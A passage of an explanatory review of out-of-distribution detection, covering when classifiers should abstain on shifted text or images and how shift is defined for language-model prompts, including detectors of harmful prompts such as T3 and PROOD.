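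| SST-2 | Yelp | 93.8 | 94.4 | +0.6 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 93.8 | 92.0 | −1.8 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.2 | 88.9 | −9.3 |
| RTE | SNLI | 75.1 | 82.0 | +6.9 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 90.1 | 77.9 | −12.2 |
| SNLI | RTE | 90.1 | 67.5 | −22.6 |

The classifier trained on single sentences from film reviews did slightly better on Yelp's business reviews than on its own kind of text. The SNLI classifier lost 22.6 points on RTE, even though Arora and colleagues didn't penalise it there for confusing "contradiction" with "neither".

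Suppose a detector flags 950 of 1,000 Yelp reviews and the system abstains on all of them. The SST-2 classifier would have labelled 944 of the 1,000 correctly. If its errors are spread evenly, abstaining avoids about 53 errors but discards about 897 correct answers. Even if the flagged reviews included all 56 of the classifier's errors, abstaining would still discard 894 correct answers.

On RTE, the same rejection rate would avoid about 309 errors and discard about 641 correct answers. This is about two correct answers discarded for each error avoided, compared with 17 on Yelp.

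### When errors are expensive

Chen and colleagues defend rejecting texts with only a background shift. They argue that accuracy tends to drop significantly on such texts, and that a conservative policy is practical where wrong predictions have very serious consequences. Two of their four background shifts are between SST-2 and IMDB, where Arora and colleagues found drops of only 1.8 and 6.3 points. A conservative policy can still be justified when the drop is small, if the consequences of errors are serious enough.

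Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs $c$, and abstaining is worth 0. If the classifier is right with probability $p$, answering is better than abstaining on average when

$$p - c(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad c < \frac{p}{1 - p}.$$

The SST-2 classifier should abstain on Yelp reviews only if an error does more than about 17 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. On its own familiar texts the limit is about 15, so at a ratio of 16 it should answer the Yelp reviews and abstain on the familiar texts. For the SNLI classifier on RTE, the limit is only about 2. Harmful errors are therefore a reason to abstain where accuracy is low, which is not always where the text is unfamiliar.

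This calculation assumes that the developers know $p$. They can measure it on familiar texts, but on texts from a new source, accuracy could be 94% or 67%. The case for caution is strongest when developers face this uncertainty. Arora and colleagues make a similar argument for healthcare, noting that the alternative, adapting a model to a new domain, usually requires data from that domain, whereas a detector has to work without it.

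Labeling a sample of texts from the new source can resolve the uncertainty quickly. With 200 labeled texts, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points for a classifier that is 94% accurate and 3.3 points for one that is 67% accurate, which is easily small enough to tell the two apart. A detector of background shift could prompt the developers to label such a sample, and the system could resume answering if accuracy proved high.

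### When near-chance confidence is right

Confidence separated SST-2 from Yelp with an AUROC of only 57.5%. This is a poor result for shift detection, but Arora and colleagues explain why the behaviour can be reasonable. A well-calibrated classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, so if it labels unfamiliar texts as accurately as familiar ones, it should be about as confident on both. A calibrated classifier would average 93.8% confidence on SST-2 and 94.4% on Yelp. Arora and colleagues suggest that when a classifier generalises this well, it might be better to work on adapting it to new domains than on detecting them.

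The classifier trained on RTE was more accurate on SNLI than on RTE. Its confidence had an AUROC of 45.1%, so it tended to be slightly more confident on the unfamiliar SNLI examples. Over all twelve background shifts, the loss of accuracy has a correlation of about 0.75 with the AUROC of confidence and about 0.3 with the AUROC of perplexity. These correlations are rough because the twelve shifts use only six datasets, but they suggest that confidence mainly detected the shifts that caused errors, while perplexity also detected many that didn't.

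A near-chance AUROC can also mean that the classifier is confidently wrong, as it was on the HANS sentence pairs. Only the accuracy on the new texts shows which of the two explanations applies.

### Counting shifted inputs as familiar

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that treating covariate shift as a sign of OOD data contradicts the main goal of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training distribution. They use "covariate shift" to mean changes in appearance, such as lighting or viewpoint, that leave the class the same. Their full-spectrum tests count images with such changes as in-distribution (ID) and only new classes as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for image detectors, uses the same rule and gives the example of a blurry dog, which a classifier should still recognise.

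In one test, Yang, Zhou and Liu trained a classifier on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The ID test images were 10,000 more MNIST digits, about 9,300 handwritten digits from another collection and about 26,000 photographs of house numbers. One set of OOD images showed letters against a background like that of the training digits. When MNIST digits were the only ID images, using the classifier's confidence to detect the letters gave an AUROC of 88.8%. Adding the other two collections lowered the AUROC to 32.5%, which means the classifier was usually more confident about a letter than a digit. The fall was this large partly because 78% of the ID images now came from the added collections.

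They also found that the usual test, with only MNIST digits as ID, didn't require a detector to recognise digits. A score based only on low-level image statistics, which capture style, detected the letters with an AUROC of 99.8%.

Their own detector removes this style component from a density, much as Ren and colleagues removed GC-content:

$$\log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n),$$

where $x_s$ is the semantic part of the image's features and $x_n$ the non-semantic part. They estimate $p(x)$ from the network's last layer and $p(x_n)$ from statistics of its first. In the full-spectrum test it detected the letters with an AUROC of 96.7%. The gain was much smaller on photographs of objects, where it detected one set of new classes with an AUROC of 74.7%, compared with 70.2% for confidence.

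A test on medical images shows why someone might not want a background shift to trigger abstention. The classifier learned to identify COVID-19 from chest X-rays collected by one source, and X-rays from other sources counted as ID. Its confidence had an AUROC of 11.3% for detecting CT scans, which means it ranked a CT scan as more familiar than an X-ray about 89% of the time. A hospital that used this score would usually reject X-rays from other hospitals before it rejected CT scans.

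Applying the full-spectrum rule to text reverses some earlier conclusions about which detector is best. With SST-2 as the familiar data, Chen and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance in the pre-trained RoBERTa accepted only 0.01% of IMDB reviews, while confidence accepted 90.5%. Distance therefore detects the shift almost perfectly. But Arora and colleagues' SST-2 classifier labelled 92% of IMDB reviews correctly, so a system that used this distance to decide when to abstain would lose almost all of those correct answers. Confidence barely detects the shift, but it would let the classifier answer most of the reviews.

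### Rejecting only the classifier's mistakes

The full-spectrum rule accepts every image of a familiar class, even when the classifier mislabels it. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) object both to this rule and to the opposite one, which rejects every shifted input. They propose a model-specific definition, in which a detector should reject an input if and only if the deployed classifier mislabels it. This applies failure detection to familiar images, shifted images and new classes.

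Two image classifiers performed very differently on ImageNet-R, which contains familiar ImageNet classes in other styles. ResNet-50, a standard network, labelled 36.2% of the images correctly, so accepting them all would mean a wrong answer on about 64%. A version of CLIP, a model trained on a much more diverse set of images, labelled 60.6% correctly, and rejecting all the images would throw away those correct answers. On another collection, whose creators had chosen images that classifiers got wrong, ResNet-50 labelled 0% correctly, so rejecting everything would lose no correct answers.

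Averly and Chao treat accepting every shifted input and rejecting every shifted input as special cases of their definition. Accepting them all is right if the classifier labels all of them correctly, and rejecting them all is right if it labels none of them correctly. Real classifiers usually label some correctly and others incorrectly.

They also found that shifted images were harder to reject by confidence when the classifier was more accurate. At a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, ResNet-50 accepted 71.6% of ImageNet-R images and CLIP accepted 92.3%. A larger CLIP model labelled 87.7% of the images correctly and accepted 96.1%. If the goal is to detect shift, confidence therefore looks like a worse detector as the classifier improves.

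Their definition also changes how to set the threshold. The usual threshold accepts 95% of all familiar inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong. Averly and Chao instead accept 95% of the familiar inputs that it gets right. Since these tend to have higher scores, the threshold rises and the detector rejects more images from new classes. It also rejects more familiar images, but the classifier gets most of the additional ones wrong.

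The definition has a weakness when a classifier is right by luck. The SNLI classifier's accuracy of 67.5% on RTE is what it would score if it classified 35% of the pairs correctly and guessed at random on the rest, since $0.35 + 0.65/2 = 0.675$. A perfect failure detector would then have to accept the correct guesses and reject the incorrect ones, although the classifier had no better grounds for the correct ones. A more realistic goal is to reject texts on which the classifier is likely to be wrong.

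### What image detectors respond to

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to test whether detectors respond more to new classes or to changes of style. To get new classes without a new style, they used 31,807 images in 637 classes that are absent from the standard 1,000-class ImageNet but come from the same larger collection. They removed ambiguous classes such as "viola", which people can hardly tell from the familiar class "violin" in a photograph.

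It can be unclear whether an input is a semantic or a covariate shift because a classifier may learn broader categories than its labels. If its only classes are "dog" and "vehicle", it may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat belongs to a new class, which makes it a semantic shift, but it could also count as a covariate shift because it is an unfamiliar kind of animal. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky removed such ambiguous cases by considering the most general categories that would still separate the familiar classes.

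They then compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, dividing each into 100 groups by each image's distance from the nearest familiar image, as measured with a separate network. At similar distances, three of the newer detectors, including energy and ViM, were better at detecting familiar classes in a new style than new classes in a familiar style. This comparison depends on how well the separate network measures distance, but two further tests also support its result. In one, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier 98% confident in the right answer, but the share of new-class images that ViM scored as less familiar than the ostrich fell from over 99% to 62%. In the other, detectors tended to flag blurry images and accept noisy ones even with untrained networks, which have no familiar data.

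Different detectors can also perform best on the same images and scores, depending on the aim. The table gives the average AUROC (%) over 13 classifiers. The first two columns of results use ordinary ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-OOD, and the last two replace the ordinary photographs with ImageNet-R.

| Detector | Photographs, new-class aim | Photographs, failure aim | Other styles, new-class aim | Other styles, failure aim |
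|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 79.8 | 86.9 | 48.0 | 76.1 |
| Highest logit | 80.5 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 68.9 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 83.1 | 38.9 | 66.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 58.4 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 59.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 52.7 |

When the familiar classes appeared in other styles, every detector scored below 50% on new-class detection. The detectors tended to rank a familiar object in an unfamiliar style as more unusual than an object from a new class. Confidence showed this tendency least and was also the best detector of failures.

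On ordinary photographs, the highest logit was slightly better than confidence at detecting new classes but worse at detecting failures. New classes count as OOD under both aims, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky traced the difference to familiar photographs that the classifier mislabelled. The highest logit was no better at picking out the new classes themselves, but it ranked these mislabelled photographs as more familiar than confidence did, which improves the score for new-class detection but is a mistake in failure detection.

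### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues reject the whole approach of detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained only on ID data. They argue that confidence reflects uncertainty about the label, and that embedding distance shows only whether the input has unusual features, not whether it comes from a different distribution.

Their strongest experiment tests how well any detector could do with the features a classifier has learned. Like Arora and colleagues, they trained an oracle on both ID and OOD examples, in this case a linear classifier that used the features of four ImageNet classifiers. The oracle still couldn't clearly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, and its AUROC remained below 95% with a much larger network trained on internet-scale data.

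Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That is too strong, because a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. In a smaller example of the underlying problem, they trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so their features almost entirely overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

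Even when the features contain the relevant differences, it may be unclear which feature dimensions a detector should use. Keeping only the most useful dimensions improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best dimensions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

Their evidence on text is one small test of a BART language model fine-tuned on MNLI. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, four scores based on the model's outputs accepted 95.0% to 95.7% of SNLI pairs, so they separated SNLI from familiar pairs no better than guessing. They accepted 83% to 88% of pairs from QNLI, which is derived from a question-answering dataset.

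The SNLI result is a failure only if the aim is to detect shift. SNLI uses the same labels as MNLI, and Arora and colleagues' MNLI classifier was only 4.4 points less accurate on SNLI than on MNLI. BART's accuracy may drop by a different amount, but a system that accepted most SNLI examples would probably be right to do so. QNLI is better evidence for Li and colleagues' argument because its task is different, which is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

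Averly and Chao's definition suggests a partial reply. If developers want to find errors, the classifier's uncertainty about the label is close to the right thing to measure, which would explain why confidence did so well in both studies of failure detection. But failure detection also has to catch inputs from new classes, because the classifier mislabels all of them, and it can be confident when it does. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, and it was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

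Li and colleagues largely agree with Yang, Zhou and Liu about background shift. They argue that many users would rather have a model that handles mild covariate shifts than one that flags them, and that trying to improve detection can make the model handle these shifts less well. They tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain on a collection of out-of-distribution examples. It improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance by more than 10%.

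They consider an extra class for "anything else" the most natural solution, but it works only if the training examples resemble the OOD inputs that arrive later. In one test, they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines. The film website could collect refund requests and train its classifier to label them "neither". This might also help with complaints about ticket prices, but probably not with neutral film reviews, which look much more like the texts the classifier already accepts.

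## Prompts to language models that have no fixed label set

A hospital chatbot built on a general language model might receive the question "Can I take ibuprofen while I'm on warfarin?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and doctors usually advise against combining it with ibuprofen because of the risk of bleeding. Three variants of the question could also arrive:

- A clinical note: "Pt on warfarin, asks re ibuprofen. OK?"
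- Slang: "on warfarin rn, can i pop an ibuprofen or nah"
- A different drug: "Can I take paracetamol while I'm on warfarin?"

The note and the slang express the same question in new words. Changing the drug alters only one word, but it also changes the usual answer, since doctors generally accept an occasional normal dose of paracetamol. The definitions that researchers use for classifiers don't easily support calling the note and the slang background shifts and the new drug a semantic shift, although those labels seem natural.

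### Why label sets don't carry over

Under the label-set rule, a semantic shift occurs when a class appears that was absent from training. A language model has no list of classes, because its answer can be any text. If every possible text counts as a class, no answer is outside the set, so semantic shift is impossible. If only the texts in the training data count, almost every long answer is a new class.

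The training data is also hard to use as a reference. Zhang and colleagues point out that it has become much broader with large language models. Developers often don't publish it, so outsiders can't check whether it includes questions about warfarin.

A prompt can also set a new task along with the text, whereas a classifier's developers choose its task before it receives any text. For example, "Reply 'blue' if this film review is positive and 'green' if it is negative" creates two new labels. "Translate this film review into French" makes the plot and the actors' names matter to the answer, although they are background for a classifier that predicts whether the review is positive or negative.

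### Task variables and background conditions

A description of the task can substitute for a label set. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) treats a task as a function from certain input variables to the correct output. A template turns these variables into a prompt, and everything in the template besides the variables is a background condition.

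In one of their tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two amounts. With lower bound $l$, upper bound $u$ and price $q$, the function is

$$f(l, u, q) = \begin{cases} \text{yes} & \text{if } l < q < u, \\ \text{no} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Replacing the dollar signs with lira signs changes only the background, because 6 lies between 4 and 9 in any currency. This is true only if all three amounts change currency together. If the bounds stayed in dollars and the price were in lira, the answer would depend on the exchange rate, and the currency would become an input variable.

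Another task is to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Anna", the name that appears only once. Huang and colleagues also tested the model with names from another language. They describe this in one place as changing the values of the input variables, and say in another that their tests change only background conditions. Both descriptions make sense, because the names are input variables but the answer depends only on which name appears twice, not on the language the names come from. An input variable can therefore carry background information.

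Huang and colleagues tried to predict when Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, would answer correctly. They compared predictions based on the model's confidence with predictions from counterfactual simulation, which requires knowing how the model solves the task. In the sentence task, part of the model's internal activity records whether the answer is the first or the second name. They copied this part from a new prompt into the model while it processed a familiar one, and checked whether the model then chose the name in the corresponding position. If it did, the model had probably solved the new prompt in its usual way.

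The table shows how the results changed when the background changed. AUROC here is the probability that a method gives a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one.

| Change | Model's accuracy | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar signs to lira signs | 96% to 91% | 79% to 63% | 91% to 86% |
| Names from another language | 98% to 83% | 94% to 77% | 99.9% to 99.7% |

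The model made more mistakes after each change, and its confidence predicted them less well. Counterfactual simulation was affected much less and was the best method in eight of ten tests with changed prompts. But the researchers deliberately chose changes that noticeably reduced accuracy, so the results don't show how often a change of background causes errors.

The method works less well when researchers know little about how the model solves a task. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, confidence was a slightly better predictor than the method under familiar conditions (81% against 79%). The questions cover subjects from algebra to international law and share little except their format.

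The definition similarly covers only tasks that someone can write down as a function. Writing the function is easy for comparing prices and possible for a table of drug interactions. But a request for help with a difficult letter to a sister has many good answers, and nobody could list in advance every detail that should affect them.

### Comparing prompts with a reference corpus

Researchers can choose a collection of prompts as a reference and measure how far new prompts depart from it, without having to describe tasks. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) did this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They took the first message of each conversation and set up 192 comparisons between prompts from different periods, groups of users or places.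 They grouped users by when they started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day.

Their main measure was MAUVE, originally a way to compare machine-written text with human text. To calculate it, researchers convert every text into an embedding, sort the embeddings into clusters, and find what share of each collection falls into each cluster. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the two lists of shares, and let $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$ be a mixture of them. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the points

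$$\left(e^{-c\,D(Q \,\|\, R_\lambda)},\ e^{-c\,D(P \,\|\, R_\lambda)}\right)$$

trace a curve, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $c$ is a constant, usually 5. MAUVE is the area under this curve. It is 1 if the shares are identical and close to 0 if the collections have no clusters in common.

For example, suppose there are only two clusters, coding questions and requests for stories. If one collection is split 50:50 and the other 80:20, MAUVE is about 0.88. If the splits are 20:80 and 80:20, it is about 0.36.

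Seegmiller and Preum also tested whether these differences affect performance. They fine-tuned small language models (7 to 14 billion weights) on the reference prompts and OpenAI's replies to them. They compared each model with an "oracle" version fine-tuned on prompts from the target period, group or place. GPT-4o judged which of the two answered new target prompts better. The remaining comparisons in the table were mostly ties.

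| What differs | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Won against the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random samples from the whole collection had a MAUVE of 0.96, so all three differences are well beyond chance. By this measure, prompts from different places barely overlapped, while those from different periods overlapped considerably. One likely reason is that each period includes users from everywhere, whereas two places have mostly different users. Language may also contribute, because the example from Paris is in French, although Seegmiller and Preum say they used only English prompts.

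They summarise the effect on performance as an average loss rate of 73%, the mean of the three figures for period, group and place. This means that the models lost 73% of their comparisons with the oracle, not that they became 73% worse. A model can lose nearly every comparison even if its answers are only slightly worse.

MAUVE didn't predict the loss rate well across the three kinds of difference. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, but the loss rate was about twice as high for user groups. This may be because the oracles were trained differently. The oracle for a period was trained on all prompts up to and including that period, so its training data overlapped with the reference data, whereas the oracle for a user group was trained only on that group. Within the comparisons over time, longer gaps tended to bring larger shifts and more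 losses.

### A new request or a new way of asking

Seegmiller and Preum call what they measure a kind of covariate shift, but none of their measures can distinguish a new kind of request from a new way of asking. If users switch from coding questions to stories, the cluster shares change and MAUVE falls. MAUVE can also fall if users ask the same coding questions more formally, because embeddings reflect style as well as subject. Their other measures, including perplexity and the overlap of short word sequences, have the same problem.

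Researchers read 90 pairs of prompts, 30 for each kind of difference, to see what had changed. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more detailed instructions about format, and heavy users often reused a template. In one pair, the earlier prompt asks for sentences containing the word "impartial", while the later one asks the model to write prompts for an image generator and follow a set structure. The task and the style both differ, so a reader can't tell how much each contributes to the shift.

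An experiment that varied intent and wording separately suggests that distance in embedding space can be much more sensitive to wording. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took bank customers' requests with 77 intents, such as reporting a lost card, and treated 38 intents as familiar and 39 as new. They also had a language model paraphrase 500 familiar requests without changing the intent. Mahalanobis distance, calculated from a language model's internal embeddings, detected the new intents with an AUROC of 70% and the paraphrases with an AUROC of 100%. At a threshold meant to reject few familiar requests, it rejected 18% of the requests with new intents and all of the paraphrases.

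A bank that used this detector would turn away customers it could help and accept most of the requests it couldn't handle. But a language model wrote all the paraphrases, and they may share a style that makes them easy to detect. Questions that customers reword themselves might be harder to detect.

### Distance from acceptable use

The reference can also be a collection of prompts that a service should accept. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) defines in-distribution prompts as safe ones and flags prompts far from them, without training on harmful examples. Its main reference set contains about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions and questions.

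The detector, called T3, uses three embedding models and calculates four numbers with each:

- whether the new prompt is as close to some safe prompt as that prompt's own nearest safe neighbours are
- how many safe prompts it is this close to
- whether any safe prompt is as close to it as its nearest neighbours among the other new prompts
- what share of the safe prompts are this close

A statistical model learns which combinations of these 12 numbers are normal for safe prompts and flags unusual ones. The table compares the AUROC (%) of one version of T3 with that of a small version of PolyGuard and Google's Perspective API, both of which are designed to recognise harmful text.

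| Harmful texts | T3 | PolyGuard | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval: offensive tweets | 99.4 | 78.3 | 92.1 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | 96.8 | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| AdvBench: requests for harmful help | 95.8 | 86.7 | 79.0 |
| BeaverTails: questions on harmful subjects | 60.8 | 80.7 | 79.2 |

T3 did very well on tweets and online comments, but these differ from the safe instructions in genre and register as well as in harmfulness, so a harmless tweet might look almost as unusual as an offensive one. The result on AdvBench suggests that T3 detects more than genre, since those prompts are also instructions. On BeaverTails, whose questions look more like ordinary ones, T3 did much worse than the other two detectors.

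The tests on other domains and languages have the same weakness. T3 detected harmful prompts about computer code and human resources with an AUROC above 99%, and harmful prompts in 14 languages with an AUROC of about 98% in each. But in all these tests the safe prompts came from the general collections. A detector could flag a harmful French prompt because it is harmful or because it is French, and only a test on harmless French prompts could tell these apart. The false-alarm rates that Ganguly and colleagues report for these tests don't apply to harmless questions about programming or harmless questions in French.

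Their closest test of false alarms used OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. They put 3,500 of the harmless prompts in the reference set and tested T3 on 1,500 others and 600 toxic ones. They report false positive rates of 22.17% and 25.17% for the two versions of T3, defined as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. But these percentages match 133 and 151 out of 600, and neither matches a whole number out of 1,500. The figures therefore seem to be the share of toxic prompts accepted when 95% of safe prompts pass. On this reading, the threshold was set so that T3 would flag 5% of the harmless prompts. The rate could be much higher for harmless prompts unlike those in the reference set.

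T3's performance may also depend on which prompts arrive together. Two of its four numbers use the distance from a new prompt to other new prompts. If a harmful prompt arrives among thousands of ordinary ones, its nearest neighbours among the new prompts will mostly be ordinary, and safe reference prompts will probably be about as close to it. In four tests without these two numbers, the false positive rate was 21% to 35%, compared with less than 2% for the full detector. A service that rarely receives harmful prompts might therefore get worse results than those in the tests.

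### Adding the model's response

Sometimes the prompt alone doesn't show whether a request is acceptable. A question about how to kill a child sounds like a threat, but it may be about computing, where a "child" is a process that another program has started. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) therefore also uses the model's response. If the model explains how to stop a process, the question was probably about computing.

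The developer first names a category to detect, such as "harmful or illegal". A language model writes 200 prompts that fit the category and 200 that don't, along with a response to each. Tint joins the embeddings of each prompt and response into one list of numbers, $z$, and fits a Gaussian distribution to each group. The score is

$$\Lambda(z) = \log \frac{p_{+}(z)}{p_{-}(z)},$$

where $p_+$ is the density for the category and $p_-$ the density for everything else. Developers rarely know the density of OOD texts, but Tint gets an estimate of it by deciding beforehand what counts as OOD.

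PROOD had an AUROC of 97.9% on AdvBench, compared with 82.1% for COOD, a similar detector that uses only the prompt. Adding the response seems to account for much of the improvement. COOD's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, was 0.87. Applying COOD's scoring rule to prompts and responses together gave 0.92, and PROOD's Gaussian distributions gave 0.93.

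The response can also mislead the detector. If the model misunderstands a harmful request and gives a harmless answer, the request and response together may look safe. If the model refuses, the refusal may reveal the category, so the detector would depend partly on the model's safety training. Tint also acknowledges that developers have to define every category separately, so an unforeseen kind of request may not fit any of them.

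### The medical question under each definition

The next table applies the three substitutes to the question about ibuprofen and warfarin. It assumes that the reference corpus consists of plainly worded questions from patients, and that the hospital wants its chatbot to answer questions about drug combinations. Because MAUVE compares collections of text, each row stands for many similar prompts.

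| Change | Task variables | Reference corpus | Acceptable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note | Background | Large shift | No shift |
| Slang | Background | Large shift | No shift |
| Different drug | New input value and new answer | Little or no shift | No shift |

Only the task-based definition separates the new drug from the new wording, and it does so because someone has decided that the two drugs determine the answer. Whether they alone determine it is debatable for the clinical note, which suggests that a doctor or nurse is asking. If the chatbot should give professionals more detail about doses and blood tests, the answer also depends on the asker's role, and the note is more than a change of background.

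With a reference corpus, the result depends on whose prompts it contains. If the hospital used its own clinical notes as the reference, the patients' questions would count as shifted and the note would not. The change from ibuprofen to paracetamol would probably still be hard to detect either way, because both are common drugs and the rest of the sentence stays the same.

All four prompts are acceptable, but a detector like T3 might flag the note or the slang if its reference set contained few similar texts. The hospital could add examples of both to that set, as Ganguly and colleagues did with the harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

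PROOD's result would depend on the category. None of the four prompts is "harmful or illegal". If the hospital chose "drug combinations to avoid" instead, the three versions about ibuprofen should fall into the category and the one about paracetamol should not. The model's responses would help PROOD here, since the model should advise against ibuprofen however the user phrases the question. But if the model wrongly approved the combination when someone asked in slang, PROOD might miss the case in which a warning mattered most.
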